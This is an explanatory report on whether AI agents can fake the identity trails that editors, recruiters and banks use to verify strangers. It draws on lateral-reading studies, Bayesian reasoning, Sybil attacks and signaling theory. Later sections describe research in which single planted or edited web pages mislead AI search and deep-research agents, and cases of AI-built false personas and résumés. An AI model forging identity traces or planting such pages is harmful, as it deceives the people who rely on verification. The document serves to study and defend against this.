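# Fabricated identity trails: can AI agents fake the evidence that verification relies on?

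## What is an identity trail, and who relies on it?

An identity trail is the set of traces a checker finds when looking someone up: profiles, articles, websites, references, records. People who have to decide something about a stranger often rely on one. Suppose a newspaper editor receives a column by email from a writer she has never met. She searches for the name and finds earlier articles in other publications, a short biography with a photograph, and profiles on a couple of social networks. The details agree, so she reads the column as the work of a real freelancer with that background.

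Each trace supports part of that conclusion. The articles suggest that other editors have dealt with the writer and were satisfied, and their dates suggest how long the writer has been working. The biography gives details she could check, such as a home town or a former employer. A photograph links the name to a face, and a profile with contacts suggests that other people know its owner. No single trace proves much, and they are persuasive mostly because they fit together.

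In November 2025, Nicholas Hune-Brown, executive editor of the Toronto magazine The Local, described a real check of this sort. He had put out an open call for stories on health care privatisation and received a promising pitch from a writer using the name Victoria Goldiee, who said she had written for The Globe and Mail, The Walrus and Maisonneuve. A search turned up an author biography, a headshot and pieces in The Guardian, The Cut, Architectural Digest and Dwell, and the magazine decided to assign the story. Hune-Brown looked harder only after that decision. Searching her name with the three Canadian titles produced nothing. A doctor quoted in the pitch had never heard of her, and The Walrus told him that she did not write the newsletter she had offered as a work sample. Ten minutes before their video call, she switched it to a phone call, then hung up when he mentioned a professor who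 denied having spoken to her.

Hune-Brown came to believe that Goldiee was a real person with ties to Nigeria, whose pitch had the hallmarks of AI-generated text. So the trail probably belonged to a real person, but it mixed true and false traces. The Guardian and Dwell really had published the articles, and both took them down after his enquiries. His first search had established that somebody was selling articles under that name, but not whether the articles were honest.

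### Some terms

*Why Reputation?* (2019), by Mike Caulfield, who teaches digital literacy, describes a reputation as "the trace of past events and current relationships in a social system". An identity trail is the portion of those traces that a stranger can find. It is normally a by-product of what a person has done. After six years in a job, for example, someone might have a staff page, some articles and a few former colleagues. The worry is that someone could fabricate these traces without having done the job.

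Corroboration means support for a claim from a source other than the one that made it. A biography and a LinkedIn page that both list work for Bloomberg don't corroborate each other, because the same person filled in both.

A persona is an invented person presented as real, with a name, a biography and usually some accounts. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), for example, reports that an Iran-linked network invented seven columnists, with biographies and social media accounts. A sockpuppet is an account that poses as a separate person while its operator also controls others. The two often overlap, but sockpuppets are a particular problem for a checker because one can vouch for another, which looks like corroboration.

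An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a browser, email or code to carry out a task over many steps. A chatbot can write a false biography on request, but an agent might also open accounts, publish the biography and answer the emails that follow.

### How skilled checkers read a stranger

Lateral reading means judging an unfamiliar source by leaving its page and seeing what others say about it. The term comes from *Lateral Reading* (2017), a study by the Stanford education researchers Wineburg and McGrew. They observed 45 people evaluating live websites: ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year Stanford undergraduates. Participants could go anywhere online, and they thought aloud while the researchers recorded the screen.

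In one task, they had ten minutes to evaluate two articles about bullying, one on the American College of Pediatricians' site and the other on the American Academy of Pediatrics' site. The Academy is the profession's main body, with 64,000 members. The College, which has perhaps 200 to 500 members, broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The researchers gave up to two points for an accurate description of each organisation. For the College, every fact-checker scored 2, while historians averaged 0.7 and students 0.16. Sixty per cent of the students thought the College was more reliable.

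Students and historians gave as their reasons the official-sounding name, the logo, the .org address and the scientific abstract. Seven of the ten historians remarked on the list of references. The College had chosen all of these features itself. Fact-checkers spent an average of 32 seconds on the College's landing page before going elsewhere. One left after eight seconds, searched for the organisation's name, and found a Wikipedia entry that described its origins and linked to newspaper coverage. He was back at the article within a minute and a half and could now see what it implied.

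A second task used minimumwage.com, which describes itself as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a "non-profit research organization". A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created both the site and the institute. All ten fact-checkers traced the site to the firm or its owner, but only six historians and 40 per cent of the students did, even after the researchers prompted those who were stuck to find out who was behind the site. Leaving a site to search elsewhere helps only if the search reaches a source that the subject does not control. One fact-checker was swayed by a New York Times reporter's account of visiting the institute's address and seeing no sign that it had an office there, while one historian's search returned a whole page of results that the organisation itself had issued.

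The last task reported in the paper asked who had paid the legal fees in a Californian lawsuit over teachers' job protection. The students were quickest here, finding a name in 1 minute 42 seconds on average, against 2 minutes 8 seconds for the fact-checkers. But full marks required finding the name in a well-established source and then confirming it in another. The fact-checkers averaged 3.6 out of 4 and the students 2.3. The fact-checkers had spent the extra time choosing which results to open and corroborating what they found.

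Wineburg and McGrew acknowledge that their sample was small, that different websites might have given different results, and that the time limits and the observer made the setting artificial. Their findings are also limited as a guide to identity checking, because both the pediatricians' group and the minimum wage site belonged to organisations that reporters had already investigated. A lateral reader could find in two minutes what had taken a journalist much longer. Most freelance writers and job applicants have no Wikipedia entry and no critics, so a checker finds only a handful of traces, many of them written by the person being checked.

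Caulfield turned the fact-checkers' habit into a routine for students. Caulfield (2019), in *SIFT (The Four Moves)*, sets it out as follows:

- Stop, and ask whether you already know the source and its reputation.
- Investigate the source, which may take only sixty seconds, to learn its expertise and its agenda.
- Find better coverage, if what matters is the claim and not the page that happened to carry it.
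- Trace claims, quotations and media back to their original context.

The routine was meant to replace the checklists that libraries and schools had long handed out, with questions about spelling, dates, contact details and the "About" page. Caulfield complained in *How "News Literacy" Gets the Web Wrong* (2017) that someone can spend 15 minutes on such a list and end up with many minor, conflicting clues. The method also covers people. In his textbook, *Web Literacy for Student Fact-Checkers* (2017), lateral readers look up the author of a piece as well as the owner of the site.

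In *Network Heuristics*, Caulfield (2019) recounts a demonstration he gave using "Maisy Kinsley", a supposed reporter who did not exist. She had allegedly been approaching investors betting against Tesla. She had a Twitter biography that mentioned Bloomberg, a professional-looking website, and a LinkedIn page with 194 connections and a Stanford degree. Her photograph matched nobody else's, because software had generated it. Caulfield ignored all this and searched a news index for her name. He found no articles by or about her, and Bloomberg's site had nothing either.

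He also warns against hunting for oddities in the profile. People who looked into Kinsley's contacts found a dog photographer named Shepard who makes paper hats. Shepard seemed obviously invented, but someone phoned his studio and learned that he and the hats were real.

### Four kinds of trace

Others reason the same way as editors. A recruiter decides whether an applicant has had the career listed on the résumé, a bank decides whether a new customer is the person named on the form, and a software maintainer (someone who decides which changes go into a shared program) decides whether to trust an unfamiliar contributor. All of them look for traces that a real person with a real past would leave, and infer from those traces that such a person exists. The traces fall into four kinds, according to who produces them.

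| Checker | Self-published | Published by a third party | Live contact | Official record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | Biography, portfolio, social profiles | Articles in other publications | Phone or video call | Seldom used |
| Recruiter | Résumé, professional profile | Former employer's staff page, press mentions | Interview, call to a referee | University's confirmation of a degree |
| Bank | Details on the application form | Credit history | Branch visit or video check | Identity document, confirmed with its issuer |
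| Software maintainer | Account profile, personal site | Work that other projects have accepted | Discussion, meetings | Seldom used |

Self-published traces are those the subject can write or edit. The basic reason to discount them, given in the textbook chapter *Read Laterally*, is that if a site is untrustworthy, its description of itself probably is too. The education field on a LinkedIn page looks like a record, but Caulfield gave himself a Stanford degree there to show that it can mislead. Agreement among self-published traces adds very little evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes people applying for remote jobs under false personas who had automated the writing of résumés with consistent work histories, education and references. The consistency gave a recruiter no evidence that the details were true, because one process had produced them all.

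A third-party trace is one that somebody else chose to publish, and its value depends on how much the publisher checked. Goldiee's bylines were genuine third-party traces, and each may have made the next easier to get. Caulfield notes that quick judgements of a person rely on other people's earlier judgements, including their errors. Hune-Brown was the third editor in a couple of months to ask about her, according to an editor who had removed two of her articles, so at least some editors were checking with one another, though late.

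Live contact is any exchange in which the subject has to respond in the moment. The Tyee's *AI Scam Story Pitches Newsrooms* (2026) describes an editor looking for this kind of trace by asking the sender of some dubious pitches for a video call. Live contact also takes the checker's time, so it tends to come late or not at all.

An official record comes from an authoritative source, meaning the body that issued or keeps the record, such as a licensing board, civil registry or university. The checker has to ask that body directly. Even if its seal looks real, a scanned diploma attached to an email is a self-published trace until the university confirms it.

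### The assumption under test

All these checks depend on fakes being hard to corroborate. Anyone can claim a career, but getting a newspaper, a former employer and a registry to support the claim should take an impostor more money, time or risk than the deception is worth. If it does, a checker can treat a well-supported identity as probably real without proving it. Banks face larger losses than magazines and check more, but they rely on the same assumption.

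Parts of the assumption stopped holding long ago. Edutopia's *What Fact-Checkers Know About Media Literacy—and Students Should, Too* (2022) points out that a professional website was expensive to produce twenty years earlier but had since become easy to make. By 2019 Caulfield already regarded photographs, websites and LinkedIn connections as nearly worthless, and expected machine-written prose to follow within a couple of years. He still trusted "stories on an authoritative and recognizable controlled domain", and thought a long history was usually harder to forge than a large following. His advice was to rely less on self-published traces and more on third-party ones, which works only as long as the third-party ones stay hard to fake.

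The rewards need not be large, either. Outrider, one of the publications that ran Goldiee's work, says it pays $1,000 an article. That is poor pay for a person who must spend months building a false career, but it might be worth the effort if software could do most of the building.

AI agents have removed the cost of faking an identity trail only if they can build all of it, including the parts that other people have to publish or confirm. The work must also be cheap once failed attempts and human help are counted, and the result must pass the checks that editors, employers and banks actually run, not just a casual search. Any one of these conditions can hold without the others. Kinsley's trail was cheap, but a single news search exposed it. Goldiee's got past several editors, but the bylines behind it had been accumulating since 2022.

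## Why does agreement between sources count as evidence, and when does it stop?

An editor who finds a biography, some articles and a profile that fit together will be more confident than if she had found only one of them. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis explained in 1946 why this can be reasonable, using the example of "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*). One such report may do little to confirm the story, which may have been improbable to start with. But a false witness could tell many different stories, so two independent false witnesses will rarely tell the same one. Lewis compared such a coincidence to repeatedly drawing the only white marble from a very large lot.

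Agreement between two witnesses can be strong evidence even when each is wrong more often than right. Suppose that any of 1,000 townspeople is equally likely to have committed a robbery. Two witnesses each independently name the right person 30 per cent of the time, and otherwise name one of the other 999 at random. If one witness names Smith, the odds are 7 to 3 that he is innocent. If both name him, the odds are about 183 to 1 that he did it.

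### What independence requires

The argument fails if the witnesses confer, as Lewis himself recognized. Olsson (2002) recounts in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that Lewis thought it absurd that unreliable reporters could serve the truth by getting together and making their stories match. Olsson adds that a well-composed novel may be more coherent than reality, though it is usually untrue.

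Independent reports can still be related. Two honest witnesses to a robbery agree because they saw the same robbery. What independence rules out is any further link between the reports once the facts are fixed. If A is the claim, and E1 and E2 are two reports of it, the condition is:

- P(E2 | E1, A) = P(E2 | A)
- P(E2 | E1, not A) = P(E2 | not A)

The bar means "given". The second line matters most for identity checks. Let A be the claim that an applicant has had the career she describes, and suppose that A is false. Independence then requires that finding a fake profile for her doesn't change the chance of finding a fake employer's page. But if one person makes both, finding the profile raises that chance, because someone who made the profile has probably made the page as well.

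Olsson argues that agreement between reports counts for less if one slightly influenced another, and for nothing if one depends completely on the other. He cites a proof by the philosopher Alvin Goldman that a witness who only copies another adds no evidence, so a biography copied across five websites counts once. Bovens and Hartmann (2006) observe in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* that sources acting in unison are indistinguishable from a single source.

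Each report also needs some credibility of its own. Lewis thought so, but the philosopher Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that enough independent agreement would leave truth as the only explanation available, even if no witness deserved any trust alone. Olsson proved Lewis right under the two equations above: if neither report alone raises the probability of A, the two together don't either. Michael Huemer, who had published the first proof of this kind, later disowned it and proposed a looser test of independence. It requires only that, given the first report, the second be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A forger who makes every trace can fail even that test, because a forger who makes the first trace will almost certainly make the second, while an honest person who leaves the first is less likely to leave the second.

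Reports that fit together better are not always more believable, even when they are independent and credible. Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets of three claims. In both sets, the chance that all three claims are true is 5 per cent before anyone reports them, but the sets differ in how likely it is that one, two or all three are false. If the sources are a tenth as likely to report a false claim as a true one, the reports raise the 5 per cent to 65 per cent for the first set and 61 per cent for the second. If they are half as likely, the order reverses, with 15 per cent for the first set and 17 per cent for the second. No score for how well the claims fit together could rank the two sets correctly in both cases. A checker therefore has to judge how reliable the sources are before giving much weight to how well their reports fit together.

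### Five traces and one forger

Bayes' rule gives a way to put numbers on this. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 90 per cent becomes 9 to 1. New evidence changes the odds as follows:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. When pieces of evidence are independent in the sense above, their ratios multiply. A trace that an impostor is as likely to have as an honest person has a ratio of 1, so multiplying the ratios of five such traces still gives 1. This is a short version of Olsson's result.

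In this example with invented numbers, a checker looks for five traces of a writer and finds all of them. An honest writer has each trace with probability 0.8. An impostor who forges them separately gets each with probability 0.1, given the effort he is willing to spend. Each trace is therefore 8 times as likely to come from an honest writer as from the impostor, and all five together are 8⁵ = 32,768 times as likely. If nine writers in ten are honest, finding all five raises the odds that this writer is honest from 9:1 to about 295,000:1.

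Suppose one impostor in ten now uses an AI agent that produces all five traces together with probability 0.5 and otherwise produces none. An honest writer still has the full set with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. An impostor now has it with probability about 0.05, nearly all of it due to the agent. The joint ratio falls to about 6.6 and the posterior odds to about 59:1. If every impostor uses the agent, the ratio is about 0.66. A complete trail then slightly lowers the checker's trust, from 9:1 to about 5.9:1, because honest writers often lack a trace and so are less likely than impostors to have all five.

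The damage is greater for checkers who look for more traces. The table gives the likelihood ratio when a checker looks for a given number of traces and finds them all.

| Traces found | Impostors forge separately | One in ten uses an agent | All use an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 64 | 10.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 512 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 6.6 | 0.7 |

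In the middle column, two traces are better evidence than five. Checking the first two catches most of the impostors working by hand, and about 85 per cent of the remaining impostors have used the agent. Impostors who used the agent have every further trace the checker might ask for, but some honest writers don't.

That last effect depends on the assumption that honest people's traces also arise independently. In practice, a long career tends to leave all five traces, while a short one may leave none. If honest writers had all five with probability 0.8, a complete trail would still count slightly in a writer's favour if every impostor used the agent, at a ratio of 1.6. If one impostor in ten used it, the ratio would be 16. Both ratios are far below 32,768, so the main result still holds.

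Even if only one impostor in a thousand used an agent, the original ratio would drop to about 640. The strength of a complete trail as evidence depends on the easiest way to get one, even if hardly anyone has found it yet.

### Cheap forgery brings more forgers

So far the share of impostors has stayed at one in ten. But if forging a trail becomes easy, more people will try it, and the prior odds will get worse as well.

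If 900 of 1,000 writers are honest and ten of the 100 impostors use the agent, about 295 honest writers and about five impostors will have complete trails, which gives the 59:1 odds above. If the agent then attracts another 200 impostors, all of whom use it, impostors will have about 105 complete trails and honest writers will still have 295. The odds fall to 2.8:1, and more than a quarter of the complete trails are false. A checker who still assumes that nine in ten writers are honest will miss part of this change.

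How many impostors arrive depends on whether forgery pays. On average it does if:

cost of an attempt < chance of passing × gain

In the example, an impostor who forges five traces separately passes once in 100,000 attempts. If an article pays $1,000, each attempt is worth one cent to him on average. With the agent he passes half the time, so each attempt is worth $500, and if an attempt costs $20, he makes $480 on average. Whatever forgers really pay, the agent raises the most they can spend on an attempt without losing money by a factor of 50,000, and it probably lowers the cost of an attempt too.

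The checker can change either side of the inequality. If a phone call catches nine in ten of the impostors whose trails hold up, the chance of passing falls to 0.05 and an attempt is worth $50. That makes forgery much less attractive, but it is still profitable at $20 an attempt. Punishment also helps, because a forger who loses money or a usable name when caught has to subtract that loss, weighted by the chance of being caught. Reuse helps the forger, because a trail used to sell ten articles can cost ten times as much to build and still break even.

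### The same problem among computers

Computer scientists met a version of this problem long before AI agents. In a peer-to-peer system, many computers share work with no central machine in charge. Such a system might keep copies of a file on several computers so that no single owner can destroy it, but the copies give no protection if one owner secretly runs all of those computers. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named this attack, in which one participant defeats the system's redundancy by forging many identities.

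Douceur considers three ways to tell whether two identities belong to different participants. A trusted authority can certify them. The system can test them directly, by demanding work that one computer could not do for both identities. Or it can accept newcomers whom existing members vouch for.

Douceur proves that an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass direct tests as ten participants. If the system tests identities one after another, the attacker can pass as any number of participants by finishing one test and using the same machine for the next.

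Vouching is no safer, because if a system admits anyone three members vouch for, an attacker who gets three identities accepted can use them to admit any number of others. Sockpuppets that recommend one another exploit the same weakness, as do applicants who control their own referees. Douceur concludes that without a central authority, the attack is always possible unless participants have nearly equal resources and everyone checks all identities at the same time, conditions he considers unrealistic in a large system.

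His model is harsher than an editor's situation in one respect, because its computers begin with no knowledge of each other. An editor may have dealt with another newspaper for years and can call someone she knows there. An official record is even closer to the authority he has in mind. But a checker who searches for a stranger's name and counts the accounts that support it has neither a known contact nor an official record to rely on.

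*Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack* argues that an attack on a computer system can be possible but not worthwhile. Each system has a critical value, and an attack is worthwhile only if the value of the attacker's goal, divided by the cost of the identities, exceeds it. The same reasoning applies to a forger. If he passes half the time, the gain must be more than twice the cost of an attempt, and if he passes once in 100,000 attempts, it must be more than 100,000 times that cost. Douceur's paper opens with Judith Donath's remark that, some claim, people can have as many electronic personas as they have "time and energy to create". AI agents could reduce the time and energy people need to create them.

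### Why the cost has to differ

A trace is good evidence only if it is harder for an impostor to produce than for an honest person, however hard it is for both. The economist Michael Spence made a similar argument about hiring in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't observe how productive applicants are, so they rely on characteristics such as education. Spence calls such a characteristic a signal if the applicant can change it, and argues that a signal separates good applicants from bad ones only if it costs the good ones less, counting time and unpleasantness as well as money.

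In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Each unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required amount of education and 1 to everybody else. If the requirement is 1.5 units, less productive workers won't get the education because they would spend 1.5 to gain 1, while more productive workers will because they would spend only 0.75 for the same gain. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups correctly.

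If education cost the less productive group only a tenth per unit, a change Spence does not make, the employer would have to set the bar above 10 units to keep them out. The more productive workers would then have to spend over 5 to gain 1, so they would stay out too, and no bar would separate the two groups.

Spence's workers really do get the education, whereas an impostor only pretends to have had a career, but the same condition applies to both signals: they must be harder to produce for people who lack the quality being signaled. Identity trails used to meet this condition rather well, because a real career leaves a trail as a by-product and an impostor had to build one on purpose. Once forgery is easy enough, an editor who asks for more articles will turn away honest beginners before forgers.

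In Spence's model, employers see how the people they hired perform and revise their beliefs, so they eventually notice when a signal has stopped working. That correction is less dependable when verifying identity because, for example, an editor who never learns that a quotation was invented will count the article as a success.

### Does a forger still have to keep the story straight?

One objection is that a long, consistent trail should remain hard to fake even if each piece is easy to fake. With five traces, a forger has to make the dates, job titles, places and names of colleagues agree. Five traces can be compared in ten pairs, and a slip in any pair could expose the forger. Lewis's argument relies on a similar point, since agreement impressed him because false stories can differ in so many ways.

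The objection is fair against someone who makes up each trace as he goes along, but weak against someone who writes the whole biography first and copies the details from it. His traces agree because they all come from one story, so the number of possible stories hardly matters. The automated résumés that OpenAI reported were consistent for the same reason.

Liars who never confer may still tell the same story more often than Lewis supposed. He treated the false stories as equally likely, and Olsson and Shogenji (2004) argue in *Can we trust our memories?* that the strong link he wanted between agreement and truth depends on this assumption. In the robbery example, one mistaken witness in ten might name Smith because he has a criminal record. If both witnesses then name him, the odds are about 54 to 1 that he didn't do it, rather than 183 to 1 that he did. Invented careers may overlap in much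 the same way, because anyone inventing a plausible freelance writer will probably think of the same well-known magazines.

Checking for consistency still helps catch mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that incoherence is often a good reason to revise a belief, even though coherence is a poor guide to truth. But real people's trails contain errors too, such as a staff page not updated since a promotion. A trail forged from one master copy may contain fewer errors than an honest applicant's.

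The objection is strongest where the story has to match facts that the forger does not control. He can make his own pages agree about a job, but he can't make the employer's records match them. A longer story gives him more of these facts to get right, and a checker can call each named employer or quoted expert, as Hune-Brown did with the doctor in Goldiee's pitch.

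## Does looking a source up still work when the search results have been seeded?

Calling a named employer takes time, so most checks start with a web search, and many stop there. That is risky if someone has seeded the results by publishing pages in advance for a checker to find. Studies of people seem to disagree about whether searching helps. In newer studies of AI agents that search on a person's behalf, a single false page often misled the agent.

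### Teaching people to look things up

Few people search well without training, even when the answer is easy to find. Wineburg (2023), in *Students Are Easily Duped Online. We Can Teach Them Better*, recounts a 2019 test of 3,446 American high school students. One task used a video that supposedly showed ballot stuffing in the 2016 Democratic primaries. Only three students traced the footage to Russia, although they all had an internet connection and a few keywords would have led them to articles by the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes showing that it came from a Russian election.

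In the same year, Wineburg's team tested whether teaching would help students in the public high schools of Lincoln, Nebraska. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, compared 271 students whose government teachers gave them six lessons in lateral reading, each about an hour long, with 228 students who took the usual course. Those who took the lessons improved significantly more. Andrews (2022), in *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, reports that their scores doubled but they still earned only half of the available points.

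A larger Canadian study tested CTRL-F, a programme of about seven hours by the civic education organisation CIVIX. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, by Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, followed 2,278 middle and high school students who took it. Of these, 316 were compared with a control group of 287 students in classes matched by teacher, and the CTRL-F students used lateral reading more. CIVIX's *The Evidence* reports that, across the whole programme, students read laterally 11 per cent of the time before the course and 59 per cent afterwards, and the share of answers citing relevant context rose from 9 to 50 per cent. A further test six weeks after the course found no decline in lateral reading.

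Results for adults are weaker. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) describes a randomised study of 2,666 adults, representative of the German population. One group learned to look up news outlets by lateral reading, and another to search for specific claims. Both became slightly better at telling trustworthy from untrustworthy material, though some gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Two weeks later, every group had improved, including the control group, and the trained groups no longer had a clear lead.

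The overall evidence still favours training people to judge sources. In *Judging a text by its author*, Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025) pooled 64 controlled studies of such lessons, covering four approaches. On average, the lessons raised performance by 0.42 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect, and lateral reading did best of the four. But results varied widely, and the predicted effect in a new study ranges from a loss of 0.33 standard deviations to a gain of 1.17.

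The classroom studies mostly used real sources that other people had already written about honestly. In a sample lesson published by Wineburg and colleagues, students look up the Against Malaria Foundation and find that an independent charity evaluator rates it highly. They then look up Joseph Mercola, a doctor with over 280,000 Twitter followers, and find that the US Food and Drug Administration has repeatedly warned him about illegal claims for his products. Their test item on lateral reading was a climate change website sponsored by fossil fuel companies. The Canadian test items included the American College of Pediatricians, which the original study of fact-checkers had also used.

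These studies are therefore good evidence that students can learn to find an honest account when there is one, but they provide hardly any evidence about how the same students would do if the people behind a website had also written the pages that support it. The sample lesson warns that information about an organisation "won't always be easy to find online", but that is a milder problem than finding information that was planted.

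### When searching raises belief in false news

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which American adults, with no training in searching, judged whether popular news articles were true, either with or without searching online first. Six professional fact-checkers from leading news organisations rated the same articles, and their most common rating determined whether an article counted as true or false. In all five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe the false articles.

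The table gives the change in the share of judgements that an article was true, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Comparison | Age of articles | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searchers against a control group | Up to 48 hours | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching | Up to 48 hours | +7.1 | +2.1 (unclear) |
| 3 | As in 2, with the same articles but new people | 3 to 6 months | +6.6 | +4.7 |
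| 4 | As in 2, with articles about COVID-19 | Up to 72 hours | +6.7 | +3.0 (unclear) |
| 5 | Searchers against a control group, with browser tracking | Up to 72 hours | +10.7 | +15 |

"Unclear" means the change was too small to distinguish statistically from zero. On a finer seven-point scale, the first and fifth experiments also found no clear change for false articles. The effects are modest but hard to dismiss, because all five experiments point in the same direction.

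The second experiment shows the harm most directly. Of the people who had correctly called an article false, 17.6 per cent changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly called it true switched to false. The third experiment found almost the same effect months later, after fact-checkers had had time to respond.

To find out why, Aslett and colleagues recorded the Google results people saw in the fifth experiment. They classed news sites as reliable or unreliable using scores from NewsGuard, a service whose journalists rate them. Of the people who looked up a false article, 38 per cent saw at least one unreliable site in the top ten results, compared with 15 per cent of those who looked up a true one.

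Searchers were clearly more likely to believe a false article than people who had not searched when at least a tenth of their links came from unreliable news sites, but about as likely when all the links came from very reliable sites. Good results therefore seem to have prevented harm without making searchers more sceptical. Aslett and colleagues don't treat this as proof that bad results caused the false beliefs, because people chose their own search terms and those who got bad results may have differed in other ways.

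The search terms made a large difference to the results. About 9 per cent of queries were just the article's headline or web address. For false articles, 77 per cent of those queries returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21 per cent of other queries. Part of that gap arises because a headline search finds the article itself, but with the original article excluded, the figures were still 57 and 18 per cent.

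One false article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the queries containing "engineered famine", 63 per cent returned an unreliable site, while none of those with "famine" alone did. People with better digital skills were somewhat less likely to search by pasting in a headline or web address.

"Engineered famine" is an example of a data void, a search topic with so little reliable material that whoever publishes on it controls the results. Reliable outlets rarely use such a phrase, so a search for it mainly returns pages by people who do. Some publishers coin distinctive phrases and encourage readers to search for them. Low-quality sites also reuse one another's stories, so several matching articles may come from a single source. Fact-checks could fill the gap, but fact-checkers never cover most false stories.

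An invented person's name can be a data void too. Someone checking a news story can reword the query and reach other reporting, as the people who searched for "famine" did, but someone checking a stranger has only the name and few details the stranger supplied. If the name is unusual and nobody else has written about the person, every relevant result comes from whoever made the person up. Caulfield could expose the fictional reporter Maisy Kinsley because he searched for her articles and found none. If someone had published a few articles under her name first, the same search would have been reassuring.

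Much of the apparent conflict between these experiments and the classroom studies comes from their different conditions. The students learned a method and practised it on organisations with a public record. Aslett and colleagues asked people to search but did not train them, and the false articles were often on subjects that reliable outlets had ignored. A trained reader might have looked up the website that published the famine story instead of the famine, and might have found a warning about the site, but the experiments did not test this.

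The German study comes closer to contradicting Aslett and colleagues, because one of its groups learned to search for claims and the researchers found no evidence that this backfired. The two teams may have measured different things. The German study scored discernment, meaning how well people tell good material from bad. In Aslett and colleagues' first and fifth experiments, searching raised belief in true articles more than in false ones, so discernment may have improved slightly even though more people believed false articles. In the other three experiments, discernment would have worsened, so the difference in measures explains only some of the difference in results.

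Another of their findings is probably more worrying for a checker who looks up strangers. Searching raised belief in true articles most when they came from low-quality outlets, by 10.5 points in the first experiment, against 4.5 for those from mainstream outlets. Searching thus helped little-known sources that told the truth, but it also raised belief in false stories. An editor's search likewise helps both an honest freelance writer with a short record and an impostor who has prepared for it.

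### When an AI agent does the searching

Many people now leave the search to an AI agent, which can read more pages than an editor has time for. That should help if the agent compares what it reads. Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested this in *Synthetic Web* by building four artificial internets, with a total of 15,476 articles on 77 websites, written using OpenAI's GPT-5 model. The articles were about invented laws, companies and events, so no model could know the answers from its training. About 43 per cent of the sites were unreliable by design, and true claims appeared in several articles.

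The researchers wrote questions with exact answers and removed any that GPT-5 could usually guess without searching, which left 587. Six OpenAI models answered each question ten times under ordinary conditions and ten times with a single false article at the top of the search results. Everything else on the artificial internet stayed the same, and the models could search and read for up to 100 rounds. The researchers told the models to be sceptical and to compare sources where possible.

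One question was about the maximum fine under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million. The false article put it at $8.7 million, cited a study that did not exist, and called the lower figure a common mistake. In a typical failure, GPT-4o searched once, read only the false article, and answered $8.7 million with 90 per cent confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including truthful ones, and still gave the false figure.

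Across all the questions, the false article cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1 to 18.2 per cent. Accuracy fell from 48.4 to 16.7 per cent for o3, from 39.0 to 8.4 for o1, and from 27.2 to 3.8 for GPT-4o. Two smaller models got almost nothing right with or without the article. The agents hardly searched any further when the evidence conflicted. GPT-5, for example, averaged 6.45 tool calls per question without the false article and 6.61 with it. The models also remained confident in their wrong answers.

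Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models treat a high search ranking as a sign of reliability. But they always put the false article first, so they can't tell how much of its influence came from its ranking. Some may have come from its wording, since an article that explains away the correct answer in advance can mislead even a reader who also finds that answer.

People did much better with the same search tool. On 50 questions from one of the artificial internets, they were right 98 per cent of the time without the false article and 93 per cent with it. The researchers offer this only as evidence that the questions were answerable. The result may also overstate somewhat how well people did, because they saw each question in both conditions and could have remembered the answer from the first time. Even so, their loss of 5 points was much smaller than GPT-5's loss of 47.

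These results are for models from 2025 and earlier, running on simple instructions. GPT-5 was the newest and strongest of the six, and OpenAI has since released much more capable models. Stronger models may resist better, since GPT-5 scored highest with the false article present, but it lost more points than any of the others. An agent required to find independent support before answering might also do better, and Shah and Ozgur suggest adding this step.

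*Synthetic Web* shows what happens when an agent meets a false page, but someone first has to get the page in front of it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied how often that could happen with deep-research agents, which run many searches on a question and write a report with citations. On 176 questions about subjects such as restaurants, dating apps and cancelling a subscription, the agents kept returning to the same few pages, which weakens the protection that running many searches might offer against a planted page. Between 17 and 23 per cent of the addresses they retrieved were on sites where the public can post or edit, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia.

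The Cornell Tech team then edited one such page to recommend something made up, and tested whether the recommendation would appear in the agent's final report. They changed only the copy the agent received, so nothing false went onto the real internet. They tested three openly available research systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| System | Altered page came up | Fake named, when the page came up | Fake named, all runs |
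|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The study's headline figure, that 38 to 51 per cent of reports named the fake, comes from the middle column and leaves out runs in which the altered page never came up. Across all runs, the figure was 22 to 37 per cent. With three altered pages, the fake appeared in 42 to 62 per cent of reports when at least one of those pages came up, and in 33 to 46 per cent of all reports. When the agents read whole discussion threads, the added text made up less than 4 per cent of what they retrieved, yet they still named the fake in 30 to 53 per cent of the runs where they retrieved it.

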